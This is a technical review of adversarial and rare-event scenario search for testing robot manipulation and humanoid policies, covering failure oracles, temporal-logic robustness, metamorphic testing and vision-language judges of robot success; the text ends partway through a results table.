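# Adversarial and rare-event scenario search for robot manipulation and humanoid policies

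## What a scenario search is and what it can establish

Scenario search tests robots by using a computer program to vary the test conditions and find those under which the robot fails. The test targets the robot's policy, the learned program that turns its observations, and often a written instruction, into movements. The conditions can be almost anything a tester can set, such as the positions of objects, the lighting, the wording of the instruction, or how hard something pushes the robot. Researchers began using scenario search because policies that pass their standard tests nearly every time often fail when the scene changes, even if the task stays the same.

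*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA) from Physical Intelligence. A VLA is a policy that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions, and it is built on a model already trained on images and text. On ten standard pick-and-place tasks in simulation, where the main difficulty is finding the right bowl, π0.5 succeeded in 98.4% of trials. A search program then moved the objects, the camera and the lamp, and recoloured the table. In the scenes it found, π0.5's success rate fell to 38.0%. The instruction stayed the same, and a repair step kept it accurate. For example, if the task named the bowl next to the plate, the program moved the bowl back next to the plate.

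The search kept these scenes because they caused failures, so the 38.0% does not estimate how often π0.5 would fail in a kitchen. The figure depends on both the policy and the search method. π0.5 scored 55.0% on scenes from an optimiser that looked for failures without regard to variety, and 77.4% on scenes scattered randomly around the standard layouts, again keeping only those with mixed outcomes. For π0-FAST, an older related policy, the order was reversed, with 29.2% on the randomly scattered scenes and 54.8% on those from the full search.

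Fixed benchmarks confirm that the weakness is real and can be exposed without a clever search. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven things in LIBERO, the family of simulated tasks that includes the ten above: object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, light, background and image noise. The success rates of some policies from that year dropped from 95% to below 30%. Adding clutter did little harm to several of them, but moving the target object did a great deal. Fei and colleagues concluded that the policies had memorised positions more than they had learned to recognise objects.

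Newer policies do better, though unevenly. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released policies on the same variations. All six scored between 96.5% and 98.1% on the standard tasks. They averaged 95% under changed lighting, but only 60% when the arm started from a different pose and 58% when the camera moved. Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which had the highest standard score, scored 40% with a moved camera. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) largely copes with changed starting poses, scoring 96.2%, but still falls from 98.2% to 60.9% under camera shifts. Another policy, tested in *RoboSeed* (2026), falls from 96.75% on the standard tasks to 80.03% over all 10,030 variants. A benchmark of this kind tests every policy on the same variants, whereas a search adapts its choice of variants to the policy being tested and can therefore find weaknesses that the benchmark's designers did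 not think of.

Legged and humanoid robots use a different kind of policy, the whole-body controller, which moves all the joints together to keep the robot balanced while it follows commands such as "walk forward". For these controllers, the conditions of interest are shoves, slippery ground and unexpected loads. Their timing matters because a push that a robot absorbs with both feet planted may topple it in mid-stride.

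In this literature, "adversarial" describes the search program. The conditions it tries could arise without an attacker, such as a bumped camera, a dim lamp or a shove in passing. Security attacks are a separate problem, and they include jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards) and adversarial patches (printed patterns designed to fool a camera). *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) also lists vulnerability to adversarial inputs separately from poor performance in unfamiliar settings.

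### The search loop

A scenario is everything the tester fixes for one test: the scene, the objects, the lighting, the instruction, physical quantities such as friction, and any disturbances during the run. A rollout is one run of the policy from start to finish. Most rollouts in this field take place in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot and the objects move and draws the images the robot's cameras would see.

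Nearly every search repeats the same four steps. It picks a scenario from a permitted set, runs the policy, checks whether the policy failed, and uses the result to pick the next scenario. The search by Zhao and colleagues illustrates each step.

The scenario space is the set of scenes the search is allowed to try. Zhao and colleagues used a space with 25 dimensions, including the position of each object on the table, the position and angle of the camera, the position of the lamp, and the colours of the table and its reflections. The width of the space matters because failures at its extremes are easy to find but of little use to a developer. When Zhao and colleagues sampled evenly across the whole valid range of every parameter, π0-FAST failed so consistently that 3,200 rollouts produced no scene with both a success and a failure.

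A scenario search varies the scene, even though the policy receives only images. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) explains that what a robot's camera sees depends on how the robot has moved so far, so a tester cannot write down a valid stream of images in advance. The tester instead describes the surroundings, and the simulator produces the images during the rollout.

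A sampler or an optimiser then proposes scenarios. A sampler draws them from a fixed distribution, while an optimiser uses earlier results to choose the next ones. Zhao and colleagues used an optimiser called CMA-ES, which keeps a bell-shaped distribution over the 25 parameters, draws eight scenes at a time and shifts the distribution towards those that scored best. They ran π0.5 four times in each simulated scene because the same policy can succeed once and fail the next time in the same scene.

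After each rollout, a failure oracle determines whether the policy failed. The oracle may be a rule, a program, another model or a person. In this case it was the benchmark's own check on whether the robot had completed the task. Every later result depends on the oracle, because if it labels successes as failures, the optimiser will search for scenarios that the oracle mislabels.

Pass-or-fail feedback gives the optimiser little guidance. If every scenario so far has passed, the optimiser has no information about which ones came close to failing. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual remedy, a cost function that measures how near a rollout came to failure. For two aircraft that might collide, the closest distance between them works well. Zhao and colleagues had only the share of failures in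 four rollouts, which can take just five values and produces many ties. They made this measure less coarse by scoring each scene against a threshold that rises gradually as the search finds more failures of a similar kind, so a scene can score well by being hard or by being unlike earlier ones. They gave a scene zero if all four rollouts failed, because they wanted some successful rollouts to retrain the policy on.

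A scenario search does not require understanding how the policy works. Corso and colleagues call this black-box testing, in which the tester supplies inputs and observes outcomes. The main alternative, proving that the system is correct, requires a mathematical description of the system, and networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for such proofs. A search can still use information from inside the policy. Zhao and colleagues used the activity of π0.5's last hidden layer to judge whether the policy represents two scenes differently, though they did not try to interpret that activity.

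To test a whole-body controller, the tester may have to choose a disturbance at every moment of the rollout. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* notes that searching for a sequence of disturbances is much harder than searching for a single one. With ten possible pushes at each of 20 moments, there are 10²⁰ scenarios.

### Any failure, the likeliest failure, the failure rate

Researchers in aviation, control engineering and automated driving developed scenario search methods before the robot policies covered here existed, and applied them to systems such as aircraft collision avoidance, adaptive cruise control and insulin pumps. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, now presents the methods in one framework. Corso and colleagues classify them by the question the tester wants answered, and much confusion about robot test results comes from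 treating the answer to one of these questions as the answer to another.

Falsification looks for any scenario in which the policy violates its specification. If x is a scenario, f(x) its outcome and ψ the set of acceptable outcomes, the task is to find an x for which f(x) lies outside ψ. The search ignores how often x occurs in real life, so the tester needs no probabilities. One failing rollout is enough to show that the policy does not meet its specification in every scenario. But Manganaris and colleagues stress that a falsification search that finds no counterexample does not guarantee correctness, and a weak optimiser will find none even in a bad policy.

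Falsification methods also tend to converge on a single kind of failure, according to *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023). Zhao and colleagues saw this with VLAs, where the optimiser whose only objective was failure kept returning to a few arrangements. Many versions of one failure are little more useful than one to a developer who wants a list of things to fix.

Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failing scenario that is most likely to occur. It maximises p(x) over all x for which f(x) lies outside ψ, where p is the nominal distribution, the probabilities with which scenarios occur in real use. Testers build p from expert judgement or recorded data. Adaptive stress testing, a method from aviation, looks for likely failures by training a second program through trial and error to cause them. Favouring probable scenarios steers the search away from very unlikely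 conditions and towards the failure an owner would probably meet first.

To rank failures, a tester needs only relative likelihoods from p, for example, that a camera 2 cm out of place is a hundred times as common as one 20 cm out. But the likeliest failure may account for only a small share of all failures. Suppose a policy fails in one scene that occurs once in 10,000 runs, and also in 1,000 different scenes that each occur once in 100,000. The analysis will correctly identify the first scene, but fixing that failure removes only about 1% of all failures.

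Failure probability estimation measures how often the policy will fail overall. The quantity is P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}], where x is drawn from the nominal distribution p and the bracketed term is 1 if the rollout fails and 0 otherwise. This is the total probability of all failing scenarios. Acceptance and certification require this figure, and estimating it needs the full distribution p, with approximately correct absolute probabilities. The failure rate depends on p, so the same policy may fail very rarely in a factory where the cameras are bolted down but often in a home where people knock them.

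*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) points out that solving this problem also answers the other two, because the estimate rests on a collection of failures and their likelihoods. Failing scenes, however many, do not give a failure rate without the scenario distribution p. The paper studied a neural network that detects runways in images, as part of the certification work for an autonomous cargo aircraft, and described its scenarios with two numbers, the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. Engineers can write down a believable distribution over those two numbers, but nobody has yet written one for the contents of a kitchen table.

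Even a correct failure rate is not enough to judge whether a policy is safe, because it counts a dropped spoon and a crushed finger equally unless the specification separates them. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that benchmark scores leave out how severe collisions are and how close people are to the robot.

### The cost of testing at random

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate, called plain Monte Carlo, is to draw scenarios from the nominal distribution, run the policy in each and count the failures. This method is unbiased and needs no optimiser, but it takes a very large number of runs when failures are rare.

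The arithmetic is short. Each rollout either fails, with probability p (now a single number, the true failure rate), or does not, so its outcome has variance p(1 − p). Averaging m independent rollouts divides the variance by m, and the estimate then has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m). What matters is the size of this error relative to p itself, for an error of one percentage point is harmless when the rate is 40% and useless when it is 0.1%. Dividing by p gives, for small p, the approximation in Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*:

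relative error ≈ 1/√(m × p)

The product m × p is the expected number of failures, and the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on it. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which means about 100,000 rollouts at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. On a physical robot, these would take 69 days at one minute each, with no pause to reset the scene. At the same failure rate, the 3,200 rollouts that Zhao and colleagues allowed each search would yield about three failures and a relative error of about 56%.

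A tester may only need confidence that the failure rate is below some limit. If the true rate were p, the chance of m successes in a row would be (1 − p)^m, which drops to 5% when m is about 3/p. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) applies the same rule of thumb to cars: to claim a given interval between crashes, a manufacturer must test for about three times that interval without a crash. The table gives figures for both requirements.

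| True failure rate | Rollouts for a 10% relative error | Rollouts without any failure to rule out this rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 150 | 6 |
| 3% | 3,200 | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 million | 3 million |

The top two rows are roughly where released VLAs stand in simulation today, the first with a moved camera and the second on standard tasks. At those rates random testing is practical, and an optimiser is useful more for finding varied failures than for finding rare ones. The lower rows matter for deployed robots. A robot that makes 1,000 picks a day and fails once in 1,000 needs help about once a day, and failures that injure someone must be far rarer. Importance sampling, which draws failures more often than they occur and then corrects the count, can reduce the number of rollouts by orders of magnitude, but the correction also requires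 the nominal distribution.

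## Defining failure with predicates, temporal logic and consistency checks

A search can find only the failures that its oracle detects. Suppose a robot knocks over and breaks a glass while carrying a bowl to a drawer, then puts the bowl in the drawer and closes it. An oracle that checks only the bowl and the drawer will pass this rollout. The optimiser then scores the scene as easy and moves on to others, and more rollouts with the same oracle will not reveal the broken glass.

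In software testing, the difficulty of judging an output automatically is called the test oracle problem. Roboticists have usually written a program for each task or had a person watch videos, but *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a vision-language model as the judge. A programmed oracle can check the final state of the scene, apply rules to the whole rollout, or compare two rollouts that should match.

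### Goal predicates

The simplest programmed oracle checks a goal condition at the end of the rollout. The condition joins predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the simulator's state, with "and", "or" and "not". The simulator holds the position of every object, so the check needs no cameras and takes almost no compute. *BEHAVIOR* (2021), a benchmark of household activities, introduced BDDL, a language for writing these conditions with predicates such as *ontop*, *stained* and *cooked*. BDDL can describe states but not a robot's actions, so the robot may reach the goal by any route.

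LIBERO also keeps its goals in BDDL files. For example, when the robot has to put a black bowl in a cabinet's bottom drawer and shut the drawer, the file requires only that the drawer is closed and the bowl is inside it. The condition doesn't check other objects, such as a glass, or how the bowl got into the drawer. Valle, Ali and colleagues (2026) report in *MANGO* that in many rollouts that passed checks of this kind, the robot had dropped the object beside the cabinet door and then pushed it inside by closing the door.

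Most predicates also have a hidden threshold. In one common set of simulated tasks, an object counts as "picked up" once the robot has lifted it by 2 cm for five consecutive frames, and as moved "near" another once the gap is under 5 cm. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), the successor to BEHAVIOR, describes the resulting changes of state as sudden and arbitrary. Opening a window by a crack turns it from "not open" to "open", although few people would call it open. BEHAVIOR-1K replaced some predicates with pairs, such as "filled" and "empty", so that a half-full cup is neither. Thresholds can also be wrong. Valle and colleagues found that one LIBERO function measured an object's height from the ground, with a limit that in some scenes lay below the tabletop, so objects resting on the table counted as lifted.

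A tester can learn more about a failure by checking each part of the goal separately. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026), a study of robots picking one object out of several, separately recorded whether the robot grasped any object and whether it ended up holding the one named in the instruction. A robot that picks up the wrong object can grasp, so the fault lies in how the policy connects the words to the scene.

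### Temporal logic and the robustness value

An oracle has to check the whole rollout to catch the broken glass. Temporal logic adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". "Always A" means A holds at every moment, "eventually A" means A holds at some moment, and "A until B" means A holds up to the moment when B becomes true. Signal temporal logic applies these operators, which can have time limits, to measured quantities such as an angle or a distance.

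Because the quantities are numbers, a formula can return a number as well as a verdict. This robustness value is positive if the rollout satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its size shows by how much. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, set out the usual rules:

| Formula | Robustness value |
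|---|---|
| measurement < limit | limit minus measurement |
| not A | the value of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| always A | the smallest value of A over the rollout |
| eventually A | the largest value of A over the rollout |

A falsification search looks for scenarios with ever lower values and stops when one falls below zero.

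If a robot must carry a full cup, keep its tilt under 30°, and leave it within 2 cm of a target, the right formula is "always (tilt < 30°) and eventually always (error < 2 cm)". "Eventually always" means that from some moment onwards the error stays under 2 cm. "Eventually (error < 2 cm)" would be too weak, because a cup that swings over the target and lands on the floor satisfies it. In a finite rollout, the value of the "eventually always" part is the margin at the last moment, since every stretch that runs to the end includes that moment.

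In one rollout the cup tilts by at most 24 degrees, against a limit of 30, and ends 1.5 cm from the target, against a limit of 2 cm. The margins are 6 degrees and 0.5 cm. The robustness of an "and" is the smaller margin, but degrees and centimetres are not comparable. Position has the smaller number here, but switching tilt to radians would reverse the order, because 6 degrees is 0.105 radians. Dividing each margin by its limit removes the units and gives 6/30 = 0.20 for tilt and 0.5/2 = 0.25 for position. The robustness value is therefore 0.20, so the robot passed and came closest to failing on tilt. The division is a judgement, because it treats a fifth of the tilt limit as equal in importance to a fifth of the position limit.

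Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem and illustrate it with a car that must travel faster than 20 km/h whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. The engine's margin can run into the thousands and the speed's only into the tens, so the engine's margin hides the speed's. Their method targets one part of the formula at a time, favouring the part on which the search has recently made the most progress, measured on that part's own scale. In their experiments, changing the units hardly affected this search.

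Even with normalised margins, the minimum gives the optimiser a poor signal because it depends on one requirement at one moment. For example, suppose a cup tilts by 24 degrees in three scenes and ends 0.2, 1.0 and 1.6 cm from the target. The position margins are 0.90, 0.50 and 0.20, yet all three scenes score 0.20, so the score does not reflect the worsening placement. A cup that tips to 24 degrees for a single frame also scores the same as one that stays at that angle throughout.

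Dhonthi, Schillinger and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints*, use an alternative from earlier work. As long as all the margins m₁, m₂, … are positive, it replaces the minimum with a weighted average:

value = Σ mᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−ν(mᵢ − m_min)/m_min)

The smallest margin, m_min, gets the most weight, and a large ν brings back the plain minimum. A separate formula for violated requirements keeps the score negative. With ν = 0.1, the three scenes score 0.49, 0.34 and 0.20, which gives the optimiser a slope to follow. ν needs to be set carefully, because with ν = 1 the scenes score 0.22, 0.25 and 0.20, and the one with the middle error looks safest. Dhonthi and colleagues raised this score to improve the skills of an industrial arm, but a failure search could equally lower it.

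### Safety rules applied to released policies

*SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used temporal logic to audit seven released policies. Its ten rule templates, in eight categories, draw on an American workplace-safety manual and food-hygiene code.

| Category | What the templates require |
|---|---|
| Collision and contact | The robot never makes unsafe contact |
| Grasp stability | Once the robot grasps an object, the grasp stays stable until release |
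| Release stability | Every object the robot releases eventually settles |
| Cross-contamination | After touching raw food, the robot touches nothing clean until sanitisation |
| Action onset | The robot starts a skill only when its preconditions hold |
| Mechanism | If a door or drawer hits something, the robot backs off and returns it to a safe state |
| Containment | Whatever the robot pours or transfers ends up in the intended container |
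| Enclosure and access | The robot reaches only into open compartments, clears them before adding items, and lets go only when an object is fully inside |

The templates refer to properties such as "raw" or "fragile" rather than particular objects, so one rule covers many tasks. The rules return true or false, like the checks in *MANIGUARD* (2026), which produce a safety signal at every step from predicates over the simulator's state. These results can be used to count violations but do not show how close a safe rollout came to one, so a search would still need a robustness value to guide it.

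Huang and colleagues expanded the ten templates into 20 rules with time limits and tolerances because applying the templates literally produced errors. The literal grasp rule flags a violation when a robot is still holding an object correctly at the end of the recording. It also misses an object slipping from the gripper if the slip registers as a release. In the expanded rules, contact, for example, counts as a violation only after it has lasted more than a second. This prevents alarms over harmless brushes, but it can miss shorter harmful contact, such as a robot knocking over a glass.

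A policy that barely moves has few chances to break a rule, so Huang and colleagues divided the number of violations by the number of occasions when a rule applied, such as the start of a grasp. They ran each policy 50 times per task, testing seven policies on 40 LIBERO tasks and five of those on 50 kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365, a harder benchmark. On LIBERO, the more successful policies were also safer, with a correlation of −0.99 between success and violations per occasion. On RoboCasa365 the correlation was +0.66, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the most capable policies are often the least safe on complex tasks.

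With five policies, a correlation of +0.66 is not statistically significant, so it cannot show that more capable policies are less safe. A separate experiment gives better evidence that a policy can become more capable without becoming safer. Huang and colleagues compared three versions of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 policy that differed only in their training data. Success on the kitchen tasks rose from 17.8% for the weakest version to 54.7% for the strongest, while violations per occasion stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. The mix of violations changed, with the rate of unstable grasps falling from 0.044 to 0.025 and the rate at which objects missed their container rising from 0.038 to 0.082.

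Success is still informative within a single policy, since failed rollouts broke rules 1.7 to 7 times as often per occasion as successful ones. But some successful rollouts broke rules too, and a goal predicate would pass them. On tasks that involved plating and serving food, successful rollouts had about 0.10 violations per occasion, compared with 0.06 for all rollouts.

The reliability of these figures depends on how often the rules raise false alarms. Huang and colleagues ran the rules on recordings of people operating the robots, where they expected few violations. In RoboCasa365, the rules flagged 0.73% of checked instances in these recordings, compared with 6.6% for the policies. A reviewer examined all 81 alarms on the human recordings, along with 19 passes, and agreed with every verdict. The audit did not cover the policies' rollouts, where the movements are clumsier and the rules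 may misfire in other ways. The rules also rely on exact contacts and positions from the simulator, whereas a physical robot would have to estimate these with its sensors.

### Metamorphic relations

Predicates and temporal rules require someone to define correct behaviour, whereas metamorphic testing requires only an expectation, called a metamorphic relation, about how behaviour should change when the tester changes the input. For example, a robot should pick up an apple in much the same way when the lamp is slightly dimmer, and the tester can check this without describing what a good grasp looks like.

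*Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) defines five metamorphic relations, which are rules for how a robot's path should respond to a changed instruction or scene. Replacing the verb with a synonym ("grab" for "pick"), adding an object 10 cm from the target, or changing the brightness should not alter the path. Negating the instruction ("Don't pick the apple") should alter the path or keep the robot still. Moving the target should shift the path by a roughly proportional amount.

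The study measured the difference between two paths by the Fréchet distance. This is the length of the shortest leash that could join two people all the way as they walk the two paths from start to finish, each at any pace but never backwards. The tests covered five VLAs (OpenVLA, π0, SpatialVLA, GR00T N1.5 and EO-1) on four tasks with two simulated robots. The study made five variants of each of 1,864 rollouts that had passed the benchmark's goal check, then applied both the goal check and the relation to all 9,320 variants.

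| Tolerance for path differences | Failed the goal check only | Broke the relation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 |
| 20 cm | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 |
| 30 cm | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 |

The goal check failed the same 4,295 variants at every tolerance, while the share that broke a relation fell from 77% to 48% and then 25% as the tolerance grew. These shares are not failure rates, because Valle and colleagues set the tolerances at about the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the path differences in a preliminary run, so shares near 80%, 50% and 20% could be expected.

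Two experts described a sample of 192 failures from videos. The failures that only the goal check caught were mostly unfinished tasks or steps in the wrong order, while the relations mainly caught roundabout paths, shaky motion and collisions. Even at the loosest tolerance, the extra object produced the highest violation rate in 14 of the 20 combinations of policy and task. Fei and colleagues found that clutter barely reduced the success rates of several policies. The two results are compatible because a robot can detour around an irrelevant object and still finish the task.

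Valle and colleagues did not measure how many of the violations were false alarms, and they describe them only as potential faults. There may be two equally good ways to reach an apple, and many VLAs choose their actions partly at random, so their paths can differ even when the scene has not changed. A tester could remove many false alarms by running the unchanged scene several times and setting the tolerance above the differences that appear. The check would still miss a robot that knocks over the glass in both rollouts, because its behavior is consistent.

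### Oracles written by language models

Writing predicates and rules by hand takes expertise, and every new task needs its own. MANGO, a system by Valle and colleagues, generates oracles from the written instruction. It breaks "store the bottle of water in the fridge" into opening the fridge, picking up the bottle, placing it inside and closing the door. It attaches a predicate to each step and records which steps must come before others. One AI model drafts the oracle, several others check it for particular kinds of error, and another accepts it or sends it back with corrections.

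About 21% of the oracles generated for ten long LIBERO tasks failed to run in the simulator, as did about 7% of those for 24 tabletop tasks with a humanoid. When a single model generated the oracles without the checking stages, the failure rates were 89% and 99%, respectively. The oracles that ran matched the benchmarks' own goal checks in 91% of 2,814 rollouts.

The goal checks make mistakes too, so agreement with them is not the same as accuracy. Valle and colleagues inspected all 263 disagreements and attributed 93 to badly written oracles, some of which checked the wrong door. In some of the others, the generated oracle was right, as when it detected that a closing door had pushed a bottle into the cabinet. In 48 rollouts of one task, the generated oracle reported success although the object had landed in its container and bounced out. Valle and colleagues blame unrealistic physics in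 the simulator. But an oracle that counts "in the container" as satisfied as soon as it becomes true tests "eventually", whereas the task requires "eventually always".

All 93 clear mistakes were false alarms among the 1,050 rollouts that had passed the goal checks, a rate of about 9%. That rate is tolerable when failures are common but becomes a serious problem when they are rare. If a policy truly fails once in 1,000 rollouts, there would be about 90 false alarms for each real failure. But the mistakes were concentrated in six of the 34 tasks, so running each new oracle on a few known successes should expose most of them.

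Dividing a task into steps also helps a developer find the cause of a failure. In a sample of 336 failed rollouts, the oracles identified the first step that went wrong in 78%, up from 50% before Valle and colleagues corrected two simulator functions, including the height check that counted objects on the table as lifted.

### Bad folds, scratches and misread instructions

Some failures that a person would notice at once, such as a badly folded towel, are hard for any of these oracles to detect. A goal predicate might require the towel's opposite corners to lie within 2 cm of each other, but a towel with aligned corners and a crumpled middle would pass. A robustness value can grade the fold, but only on the features someone has chosen to measure. A metamorphic test could compare folds made under two different lamps, but the distance between gripper paths is a poor measure of the cloth's shape.

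Measures of motion do not reliably separate failures from successes either. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) tested a range of them on VLA rollouts. Most could separate failures from well-executed successes, but nearly all struggled to separate failures from mediocre or poor successes. Some failed rollouts scored well because the robot had moved smoothly.

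A scratched table is harder still, because simulators for robot manipulation generally compute contacts and forces but not surface damage. The tester has to choose a stand-in, such as "always, the force on a sliding object stays below 5 newtons", and then check whether that limit protects the table. SafeManip's contact rules set no limit on force and allow a held object to touch the surface it was resting on when the robot grasped it, so a robot could drag a heavy pot across the table without violating them. A metamorphic test would probably miss the damage too, because lowering the gripper by 1 cm can cause a scrape, and the strictest tolerance in the study by Valle, Segura and colleagues was 10 cm.

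Failure is hard to define when an instruction is ambiguous, because the tester may not know what the person wanted. Told to clear the table, a robot might throw away an unread letter along with the used napkins. The goal predicate is true because the table is empty, and the safety rules hold because the robot dropped nothing and hit nothing. A tester could add a predicate about letters, but would have to think of letters first. MANGO does not address this problem because it is built on the assumption that the instruction conveys the intended goal. Metamorphic testing can help if the policy behaves differently when the wording changes. If the robot throws the letter away when told to "clear the table" but puts it on a shelf when told to "tidy the table", the tester learns that the policy's treatment of letters needs attention, without having decided in advance where letters belong. If the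 robot throws the letter away in both cases, the test passes and does not reveal the problem.

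## Vision-language models as judges of failure

A physical robot has no simulator state, so a goal predicate cannot check whether the bowl is in the drawer. Someone has to watch the robot, or a model has to infer the result from camera images. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text, can do this. The tester gives it the instruction and some frames from the rollout, and it returns success or failure. The same VLM can judge towel folding and cup stacking without a new program for each task, because only the instruction changes.

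Saurabh and colleagues proposed VISOR, a judge that consists of a general-purpose VLM and two short prompts. The first prompt states the task and describes the images as ordered frames from a video of a robot, and the VLM responds with one of two labels. If the robot succeeded, the VLM uses the second prompt to rate the quality as high, medium or low, with a written rule for each rating. A verdict costs about $0.03 and takes about 7 seconds.

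*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes a judge trained specifically to decide whether a robot succeeded at its task. The model receives ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera. It compares its scores for the words "true" and "false" and converts them into a probability of success, without writing an answer. On a rented H100 processor, a verdict takes 0.26 seconds and 1,000 verdicts cost about $0.19, so a tester can afford to judge every rollout of a large search.

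### Accuracy across fourteen sources

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests thirteen models on 2,197 recorded attempts from fourteen public sources, twelve with physical robots and two simulated. The robot failed in 1,176 of the attempts, and three quarters of these failures happened naturally rather than by design. Models are scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on successes and their accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.50.

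The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77 across the sources, ahead of Gemma-4-31B at 0.75 and GPT-4o at 0.69. The top two models scored 0.90 and 0.95 on one set of staged failures, but no model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that involve a lot of contact, such as aligning and twisting parts. The judges did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but scored close to chance when it depended on whether two things touched. In a view of the whole workspace, a peg that stops just short of its hole may differ from a fully inserted one by a few dozen pixels.

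Other researchers had fine-tuned five of the thirteen to detect robot failures, and all five scored below the general-purpose models they were built from.

| Specialised judge | Balanced accuracy | Its base model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

RoboFAC-7B had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the test recordings were failures. On a balanced sample from the same source, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

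Guardian works better on data like its own training data than on data from other sources. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 31,000 examples, many of them manufactured failures. In simulation, they altered the robot's movements. For real recordings, they either kept the video and changed the instruction, or replaced the final image with the first so that nothing seemed to have happened. Guardian scored 0.74 and 0.85 on the two FailBench sources that came from the same researchers, close to its published results. On the other eleven, it averaged 0.60, against 0.64 for its base model. A judge trained on manufactured failures can learn to recognize artifacts of how they were made, which natural failures lack.

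Navasardyan and colleagues also read the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B and found that it tended to favour success when the evidence was ambiguous. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl and the bowl stays empty, but the model's reasoning described the apple as inside it. This inspection was informal and covered a small share of the errors. Wrong answers came with longer reasoning than right ones, so a larger reasoning budget would not obviously reduce errors. All the recordings show arms with simple grippers at a table, so the study did not test how well the models judge humanoids or dexterous hands.

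### Why RoboJev scores 95%

RoboJev's main result is 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 rollouts of the SO-101, a low-cost arm. Its training data included 1,388 rollouts from the same collection. Chen kept whole recording sessions and two of the eight tasks out of training. RoboJev scored 92.5% on those two tasks. A second test used 459 rollouts from eight settings that had other laboratories, robots or camera positions and were not in the robot-specific training data.

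| Judge | Frames from the main camera | SO-101 | Unseen settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 10 | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| The model RoboJev was trained from | 10 | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

Fine-tuning added seven points on the familiar robot and nothing elsewhere, which agrees with FailBench. But fine-tuning explains only part of the gap between 95% and 77%, since GPT-6 Astra reached 93.3% on the SO-101 with fewer images and no such training. FailBench's best score on 300 rollouts from the same SO-101 collection was 0.78. The benchmark used older judges and kept only the rollouts of π0.5. That policy was the most successful of the seven in the collection, so its failures may be closer to successes. FailBench also averaged over sources as hard as the assembly tasks.

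The two studies' results nearly match for unfamiliar laboratories. Both studies used recordings gathered to test Robometer, a model that scores robot videos, and the best FailBench judge scored 0.83 on the recordings included in FailBench. A tester who uses a current VLM to judge a new robot should expect a score near 80% rather than 95%.

Chen had one person label 200 videos from public robot datasets. RoboJev's accuracy of 93.3% applies to 135 of them and leaves out the hardest cases, the 65 videos in which the outcome was unclear.

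### Precision, recall and confidence

Saurabh and colleagues tested VISOR on 1,032 simulated videos, half of them successes, and ran each judge ten times. The judges were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. They dropped four open models that had labelled every video a success in a pilot study. Precision here is the share of "success" verdicts that were right, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge recognised. A tester looking for failures wants two other numbers, which can be calculated from precision and recall because half the videos are successes.

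| Judge and task | Precision | Recall | Failures caught | Successes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, move near | 0.84 | 0.25 | 95% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1, pick up | 0.78 | 0.54 | 84% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, put in | 0.98 | 0.74 | 98% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1, put on | 0.96 | 0.75 | 97% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, move near | 0.56 | 0.73 | 43% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, pick up | 0.61 | 0.84 | 46% | 16% |
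| Gemini 2.5 Flash, put in | 0.78 | 0.65 | 82% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, put on | 0.67 | 0.87 | 58% | 13% |

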